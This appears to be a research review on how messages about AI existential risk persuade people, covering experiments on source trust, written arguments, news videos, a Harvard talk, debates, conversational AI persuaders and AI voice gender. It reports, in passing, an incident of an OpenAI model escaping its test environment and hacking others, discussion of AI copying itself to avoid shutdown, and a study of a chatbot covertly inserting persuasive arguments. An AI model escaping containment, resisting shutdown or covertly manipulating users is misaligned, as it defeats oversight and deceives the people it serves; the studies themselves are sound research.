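In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a comparable amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert, according to *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026).

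Trust in AI does seem to make some difference. Costello and colleagues combined three of their experiments, with 2,594 people, in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. For each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, the conversation lowered belief by about 2 more points out of 100. Even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by about 11 points. If trust caused this difference, a label that made people trust the speaker slightly more would change the result by only a point or two. An effect that small is easy to miss in an experiment, which may be why Goel found an advantage for experts and Boissin and colleagues did not.

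Knowing that an AI wants to persuade them may not make people much harder to persuade either. When Costello and colleagues told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 when the researchers described the AI as neutral. The difference was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the warning cut the AI's effect by more than half.

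People may even be more open to arguments from an AI than from a person. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position on subjects such as vaccination. Participants were more open to the same arguments, more willing to share them and less hostile towards the other side when they thought the author was an AI. They thought an AI would be better informed than a person, less biased and less interested in winning.

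Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to cover studies up to October 2025, describes several in which an AI label made a message less appealing. Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to follow legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer when they didn't know which was which, but that this difference disappeared when they knew.

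Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Lu and colleagues asked how open people were to an argument, which isn't the same as accepting it. Teigen and colleagues asked how persuasive it seemed, and people can call an argument unpersuasive even after it has changed their minds. In a study by Böhm and colleagues, participants who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent, but they didn't think the advice was worse and were just as willing to use or share it. The experiments comparing video with text found a similar split.

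It also matters whom the AI is compared with. People arguing about vaccines may suspect that a human opponent is biased, so an AI seems fair by comparison. The AI has less of an advantage over an expert they already trust.

People might stop seeing an AI as neutral when the subject is AI. A listener who hears a chatbot dismiss the risk of AI takeover may wonder whether its developer trained it to be reassuring. If the chatbot instead warns of it, the listener might take this as an admission against the developer's interest, or as an imitation of the many warnings people have written. The experiments on vaccines and conspiracy theories can't show which interpretation people would choose.

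### When the experts disagree

Most of these experiments gave people one source for each message, but anyone who follows the debate about AI risk soon hears several, often with equally good credentials. A listener may hear Christiano's warning and a dismissal by another eminent researcher in the same week. The expert label that impressed uninvolved students in Missouri then applies to both speakers, so the listener needs some other reason to prefer one.

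When experts disagree in public, listeners who understand the arguments can compare them. Other listeners may side with the speaker who seems more likeable or more certain, so the disagreement could make voice more influential. This is a prediction from theories of persuasion, and none of these experiments had people listen to two opposing experts.

People's existing opinions will also affect which expert they find convincing. When the Yale students read an article from a trusted source, 72% of those who already agreed with its conclusion thought the facts justified it, compared with 50% of those who didn't. For distrusted sources, the figures were 51% and 37%. Prior agreement made about as much difference as the source, so someone already worried about AI will probably think a worried expert reasons better than a calm one.

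People may disagree about who is an authority. Almost everyone in the Yale class trusted Oppenheimer and distrusted *Pravda*. But when listeners hear that a speaker founded an AI safety organisation, some may take this as evidence of knowledge and others as evidence that the speaker depends on public alarm. If the description raises belief in the speaker's claim by 5 points for half the audience and lowers it by 5 points for the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the description influenced everyone.

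The small average difference between scientists and journalists could come from opposite reactions like these partly cancelling out. Brodeur and colleagues planned to examine whether their results varied with people's trust in scientists and in the news, but left that analysis for future work. It could show whether a scientific source helps with people who trust scientists and backfires with those who don't.

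Financial interests can count against speakers on either side of this debate, but they can also make a warning more credible. A board member who warns about his own industry appears to be speaking against his interest, which gives listeners some reason to take him more seriously, though they may not. In Van Zant and Berger's television experiments, a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer lowered ratings only slightly, even though that was a simple conflict of interest. Researchers could test the more complicated case by playing everyone the same warning and telling some listeners that the speaker would gain if AI companies grew, and others that he would gain from tighter regulation.

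Agreement among experts might persuade people more than any single name. In the conspiracy experiments, belief tended to fall more when the AI's opening message relied more on credible sources and expert consensus. An increase of one standard deviation in that reliance went with a further drop of about 3 points, compared with nearly 5 points for facts and rebuttals. Costello and colleagues didn't randomize the use of sources and consensus separately, so something else about the conversations may explain the difference.

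Experts overwhelmingly reject the theory that the moon landings were fake, so an honest speaker can cite their consensus against it. Experts have no such consensus on AI takeover. A speaker who quotes only alarmed researchers, or only calm ones, can give the impression that experts agree without saying anything false.

Researchers could test how the impression that experts agree affects people by giving everyone the same arguments about AI risk and varying what they say about expert opinion. One group would hear only from experts who accept the arguments, and another would hear an accurate account of how experts are divided. The experiment would need weak arguments as well as strong ones, because people who believe that experts agree may not check the reasoning.

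## Tests of AI risk arguments on the public

Searches found no experiment that randomly assigned people to either read or hear an AI risk argument, or to hear it in different voices or from different speakers. One may exist under a title that doesn't mention voice, and campaign groups may have run tests they never published. Researchers have measured how people's views of AI risk change after they read headlines and short arguments, watch news videos or attend a lecture. The results give a rough idea of how much the argument itself changes people's views, and so of how much a voice could plausibly add.

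### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments tested written news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

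Participants then rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of existential risks by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, they raised ratings by 0.31, about 3% of the range, and the increase was no longer significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

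If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which would be fairly typical, the headlines shifted answers by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. On a 100-point question with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 5 or 6 points. But the question's wording makes any conversion to probability doubtful, because someone can think AI is capable of causing extinction and still consider extinction very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that their question combined different judgments, and in later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

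The experiments were mainly meant to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that already occur. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines seemed to make present harms look less significant, by 0.42 points out of 10. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that such warnings could still affect what institutions fund and regulate.

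### Ten arguments and one about music

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe an informal survey that tested ten short written arguments for AI risk on Americans. Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

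Of the 500 people in the main round, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate was initially around 24%, although half the participants said 11% or less, and it rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the more successful arguments concerned catastrophic tools. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the argument that developing AI puts humanity at risk because AI will speed up the development of other technologies that would endanger humanity, and give more people access to them. This and other arguments about familiar human failings raised estimates of AI risk more than arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents, which are closer to Christiano's.

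Grace and Young also included an eleventh argument as a check. They introduced it like the others, as a reason to think that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It should not have changed anyone's estimates, yet two of the ten real arguments did worse than the music argument at raising them, and participants rated eight of the ten less compelling.

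Participants may have been more discerning than this ranking suggests. One reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the music text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. Participants may have rated it for that and ignored the claim about a threat. The ranking is also unreliable because only about 45 people read each argument, enough to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

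The music argument also gives reason to doubt that the AI risk arguments caused all of the 1.3-point average rise. Some people will give a different number the second time whatever they read in between, especially if they answer with a slider and can't remember where they left it. Without a larger group reading the music text, nobody can tell how much of the small rise came from the AI risk arguments.

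Objections may have mattered more than the arguments. In a first round with 40 people, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. One counterargument was that a worry about what people would do with AI's power applies to anything that makes people more powerful, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. In a later round without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, but the results suggest that a one-sided podcast and a balanced one could move listeners in opposite directions, whoever is speaking.

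The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told participants that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. Several readers of the results noted that someone who had said 24% has a good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. An expert's number can therefore matter more than the fact that an expert gave it, and Christiano's "coin flip" might have raised the same person's estimate. One reader suggested repeating the test with named people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger. That would come close to the missing experiment on speakers, provided each gave the same argument and the same number.

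Noah Wilson got a much more dramatic result by asking people whether their own concern had changed. Wilson gave each of 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, one of four texts about catastrophic AI risk that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, so the result relies on people's own judgment of whether they had changed, and after reading a warning they could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. The four texts did not differ significantly in effect, but with 25 readers each, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

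### Which warning would make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages by how strongly each would move them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each. They saw each message about three times.

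Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups, but they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking can't show whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. Suppose a message about extinction raised everybody's estimate of the risk by 10 points, while a message about jobs only reminded people of a worry they already had. Most people might still pick the jobs message as the one that would make them sign a petition.

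Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see an AI takeover as remote from their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest a simpler explanation, since participants thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms. People may also doubt that a petition would do much to prevent extinction.

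Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a message that begins with current concerns such as jobs and harm to children, then describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked others, and only then raises future catastrophes. The message ends with proposals for regulation. Engagious describes this sequence as a compelling case for safety rules to men and women on both sides of politics, but people can support such rules without raising their estimate of extinction risk.

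Emotion may also affect people's sense of risk and their support for regulation differently. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which summarises an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility of the message were the main factors in raising people's sense of risk. Showing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear in winning support for it. A speaker can convey fear by tone of voice, but has to explain in words why a law would be effective. If the dissertation is right, a speaker's delivery should do more to worry people than to win their support for a policy.

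### News articles and videos

Only a few studies have used recorded speech. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. They were divided into ten groups of 50, and each group read one news article or watched one video about AI risk. Before and after doing so, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

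Videos did better than articles by 4.8 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. But the videos and articles differed in their wording, arguments, outlets and the people they featured. A CNN video did especially well. One reader of the results thought this was because Stephen Hawking appeared in it, and another thought it was because the writer James Barrat spoke so smoothly. Having another group read an exact transcript with the same names in it would have tested whether the words and Hawking's name were enough without the pictures and voices.

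Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. She counted them as more aware if they added AI or moved it up the list, and between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item. She counted anyone who moved AI down as showing no effect. Under that rule, 20% of the participants in Grace and Young's survey would have counted as successes, and the 15% who went the other way would have counted as showing no effect. The average estimates reflect changes in both directions.

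In April 2023, a follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The table gives the approximate average rise in participants' estimates of the chance of extinction, and in their concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in estimate (points) | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
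| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

The two Fox News items come closest to comparing text with video about AI risk. The video raised the average estimate about twice as much as the article did, but raised concern slightly less. The median estimate changed little after either, so the video's larger effect on the average may come from a few viewers who changed their answers a lot.

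The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the two essays in *Time* are at opposite ends of the table, so either the essay mattered much more than the magazine or the differences are mostly chance. With 50 people per group, and individual changes that vary by perhaps 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two items is about 4 points, so even a 7-point gap is not convincing evidence that one item was more persuasive than another.

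Length is another possible explanation, since the Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* describes a randomized experiment on a different subject, in which an AI-generated video was no more effective than a long plain text, and both were more effective than a short text. A video about AI may persuade people more than a short article just because it contains more of the argument.

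All these items raised estimates much more than the short arguments in Grace and Young's survey did. The claim that AI could cause extinction was newer then, and before seeing anything, only about 7% of the Observatory's participants in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause. But neither study had a comparison group that watched or read something unrelated, so the rise may include the effect of being asked about extinction twice with a warning in between.

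### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the one careful before-and-after survey of live speech, conducted at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

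Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. It is the middle person's answer, here the 45th of 89, so it jumps by 20 points once enough people move from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

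The change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If the argument is what moves people, newcomers should shift more than those who have already heard it, because hearing it again provides little new evidence. But newcomers may also have been readier to trust a confident speaker, since they had less other information to rely on. Participants also reported their previous exposure only after the event, so someone whose estimate had just jumped may have concluded that they couldn't have known much before. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so their apparent move downwards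 means very little.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate at the start was about three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Less interested or more hostile people might have reacted quite differently to the same talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second, the average rise is too high.

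The survey also had no comparison group. Some of the audience might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about extinction without a speaker, and some may have felt that they were expected to give a higher answer. Even if the event caused the whole rise, the survey can't separate the effect of Soares's voice from the effects of his argument, his standing, his answers to objections and a hall full of interested people. People who read his book instead might have raised their estimates as much.

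Soares's answers to objections may have been especially important. In the survey by Grace and Young, counterarguments went unanswered and seem to have reversed the effect of the written arguments. At Harvard, Kestin also raised counterarguments, but Soares could reply, and estimates still went up. If listeners can judge an expert partly by how well they deal with objections, as Goldman thinks, good answers are a sensible reason to be persuaded. But this is an advantage of conversation over monologue, and a transcript would preserve most of it.

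Kestin and Soares's event is on YouTube, so other researchers could randomly assign people to watch it, listen to it or read a transcript.

### When both sides speak

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds.

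*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) reports that the video of the debate ends with a final vote of 61% in favour, but a reader's comment below it gives the organiser's later tally of 64%. The later figure matches Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The voting system had broken down, so the audience voted by email afterwards. Nobody has reported how many did, and a three-point swing could easily come from differences in who replied.

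Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the vote shows only a net swing of three points. The swing would have been the same if 15% had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 12% to the other. A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who became much less worried but still thought the threat was real.

The change was so small and uncertain that it hardly needs an explanation, but two plausible ones have been offered. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the better arguments. He suspected that their opponents had gained from familiar points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. This fits Chaiken and Eagly's finding that easy messages are more persuasive when spoken. A reader thought Mitchell's confident manner had helped.

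Much longer discussion did not lead people to agree either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read background material, wrote to each other, talked on video calls and looked for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

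At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, which are similar proportional changes, but the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard.

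Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. The sceptics tended to doubt that arguments with many theoretical steps help predict the future, much as Alexander does after reading Velikovsky. They said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two groups were closer over the very long run, putting the chance of some severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, at 40% and 30%.

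The researchers had picked these people because they disagreed strongly, and most had already thought hard about forecasting or AI. Their stubbornness is therefore weak evidence of how a newcomer would respond to a podcast. It fits the pattern at Harvard, where people who already knew the arguments barely changed their views. A better speaker is unlikely to persuade listeners like these when weeks of discussion did not.

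### How much a voice could add

The studies that asked for a probability give a rough scale.

| What people read, saw or did | Change in estimated risk (points) |
|---|---|
| One short written argument (AI Impacts) | +1.3 |
| One news article or video (Existential Risk Observatory, first study) | +6.8 |
| A talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | +6.4 |
| Eight weeks of discussion, sceptics (Forecasting Research Institute) | +0.02 |
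| Eight weeks of discussion, worried participants (Forecasting Research Institute) | −5 |

The first three figures are averages and the last two are changes in the median. None comes from a comparison with people who received no argument, so the first three probably overstate the argument's effect somewhat. The controlled experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest a similar range, with an effect equivalent to 5 or 6 points if their question had been about probability. A single argument or news item about extinction therefore seems to raise the average estimate by 1 to 7 points, and most people who read a short argument don't change their answer at all.

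Content can have a larger effect when it provides new and specific facts. Brodeur and colleagues tested a warning about AI's electricity use, which moved opinions of AI's environmental effect by about half a standard deviation. Arguments about AI takeover rarely have figures like those on electricity use to support them.

In the political experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, video had roughly twice the effect of a transcript. If hearing a speaker also doubled the effect of an AI risk argument, it would add another 1 to 7 points, and probably fewer for people who already know the subject. The television experiments implied an effect of 4 to 7 points for a persuasive reading. That is near the top of this range and three to five times the effect of a whole written argument in Grace and Young's survey, which is another reason to think the estimate is too high.

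An extra 1.3 points would be very hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment comparing two recordings would need about 5,900 people per recording, or around 3,300 if it also asked participants for their estimates before they listened. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people for the second design across their three experiments, but all the studies of speech and video about AI risk had fewer than 1,000 participants combined.

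## Experiments with AI speakers

An AI system can read a prepared text aloud, or argue with a listener and answer objections. Researchers can change its voice from one call to the next while keeping its instructions the same. Most experiments so far have used typed conversations, which provide a baseline for judging what a voice might add.

### Typed arguments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for conversations in which an AI argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

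Other participants only read a 200-word message written by an AI. Conversations changed opinions more than the message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, which made them 41% and 52% more persuasive. Video might outdo a transcript by about as much, 2 or 3 points. But the conversations also took longer than the message and had room for more information, so the back-and-forth may not account for the whole difference. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original change remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

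The models were most persuasive when they used many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. An AI arguing about takeover would have fewer checkable facts to offer than one arguing about housing or hospitals, so it might move people less.

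The later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. People typed to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers also did worse than the AI. Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

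The AI's speed seems to explain its advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Speaking instead of typing would speed up human debaters and slow down the AI. A debater who needs 95 seconds to type 54 words can say them in about 20, while an AI needs about two minutes to say 294 words at a normal speed. If the AI spoke for half of a 14-minute call, the typical length of the typed conversations, it would say about 1,050 words. The unrestricted AI typed about 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one about 350. A speaking AI would therefore probably persuade people less than a fast-typing one, and its advantage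 over a good human speaker should shrink. The experiments on fast speech suggest that speeding up the voice to fit in more facts could make the argument harder to judge.

No one has run this comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that people may be more or less persuasive in speech than in text, since rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more when people speak. But they don't expect a large difference, partly because Wittenberg and colleagues found video had only a small advantage over text.

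They also followed people for much longer than most persuasion researchers do. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation with an AI about the dangers of AI might therefore still have a small effect months later.

### More claims, more mistakes

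The most persuasive settings also produced more inaccurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, whose scores closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. With the most persuasive combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

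The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, more of its claims were false, but it became no more persuasive. A simpler explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes of opinion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. These are correlations, since the researchers did not randomize how accurate each conversation was. They still suggest that people were poor at telling true claims from false ones, even though they could stop and reread every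 sentence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that have a correct answer. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser who argued for a right or a wrong answer. In one version, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to follow an AI's advice 67% of the time if it had always been right, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong.

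Without that feedback, participants couldn't tell the AI that was always wrong from the one that was always right. The first persuaded them 48% of the time and the second 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues don't regard as meaningful. True answers were easier to argue for only when participants had started out confident in their own answer. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time.

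Someone who asks a chatbot about AI takeover is like the people who got no feedback, because nobody can tell them afterwards whether its argument was right. Their best protection may be to test the chatbot on questions whose answers they can check, although a chatbot that is reliable on physics puzzles could still be wrong about the future of AI.

Facts may also change what people think without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 versions of an AI conversation. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and how much people felt they had learned predicted only the change in attitudes. A chatbot could therefore convince people that AI needs stricter rules without getting them to sign a petition.

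### Eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with an AI that was trying to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports what happened when a chatbot slipped arguments into ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

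For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs or the effects of AI on society. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their views.

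Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to prompt it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

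The covert arguments persuaded less than the open conversation did, and their rarity explains at most part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 among people the covert arguments reached, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than others. Timing may account for some of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, while a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. The effect was about 0.10 among people who had an opening in the last day, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

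The covert chatbot affected how people rated it more than it affected their views on basic income. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, they rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it, but found it about as trustworthy.

On a 100-point question about AI takeover with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would be less than 1 point, and an effect of 0.36 would be 9 points. A voice assistant that occasionally mentioned AI risk in a conversation about the weather would probably change people's views very little. A podcast about AI risk doesn't have this problem, because its listeners have chosen the subject and hear about it for an hour. The chatbot in this experiment also had a hands-free voice mode, but the researchers randomized what it argued, not whether people heard or read it.

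### Phone calls in male and female voices

Researchers at Brigham Young University ran the largest experiment on how an AI's voice affects political persuasion. In it, 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same instructions and randomly assigned each one a male or female voice. *The Sound of Persuasion* and a conference paper by Jessica Preece, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, describe the experiment.

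Earlier studies found that men and women differ in how well they persuade people about politics, but could not explain why. Women's voices may make listeners think of stereotypes about expertise and authority. Men and women also tend to choose different arguments and build their sentences differently. The effects of voice and argument are hard to separate with human speakers, and an actor reading a script can't respond to what the listener says. An AI agent can hold a real conversation in either voice and take the same approach in both.

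Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took a political position that conflicted with gender stereotypes. Taking such a position did not make male voices less persuasive. Role congruity theory, which holds that people react badly to someone who departs from what they expect of that person's gender, predicts this result. For example, if listeners expect women to care more about childcare and men about defence, a female voice calling for a bigger army might lose some influence, but a male voice calling for more nurseries would not.

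With about 2,150 people for each voice, the experiment could reliably detect an overall difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, or 2 points on the takeover question. In Van Zant and Berger's experiments, a persuasive reading had an effect of between 0.15 and 0.28 standard deviations. This experiment gives good evidence that neither male nor female voices have a general advantage that large.

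The overall difference can be small even when the difference on particular topics is larger. If a female voice lost 0.1 standard deviations on half the topics and nothing on the others, its average loss would be 0.05, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The evidence for a penalty on particular topics is weaker than the evidence on the overall difference, because testing for it means comparing four groups instead of two. If the topics divided evenly, each group had about 1,075 people, enough to detect a change of 0.17 or more. If the true penalty is smaller than that, the experiment's estimate is probably too large.

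The agents could also use different words even though they had the same instructions. If people interrupted a female voice more often or challenged it more sharply, the agent had to spend more of the call defending itself. The experiment therefore measured the full effect of the voice, including how people treated it. This is realistic for a phone call, but the effect could be different for a recorded lecture, where the words are fixed.

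The effect of gender stereotypes could depend on the AI risk claim. A female voice warning that chatbots are harming children fits the stereotype of women as carers, but one explaining how training shapes an AI system's aims may conflict with the stereotype of men as technical experts. A publisher who used a female voice for both might lose some persuasiveness only on the second. Nobody has tested this, and stereotypes about who understands AI may differ between audiences.

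A smaller experiment on climate change also found no difference between male and female speakers. In Liu's *Gendered Science Communication*, 645 Americans heard the same message from men and women with voices of different pitch, and all the speakers changed listeners' beliefs about the climate to a similar extent. The comparison between men and women could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, and the comparisons between pitches had fewer people in each group. So this result is compatible with the experiments by Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, in which a lower pitch made the same speaker more persuasive.

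The Brigham Young group is also studying how people perceive voices of different genders, races and accents. Its *LLM Voice Pilot* covers perceptions such as warmth and competence, which could help explain the results of the phone calls, but a voice that sounds competent does not necessarily persuade people.

### Tone on sales calls
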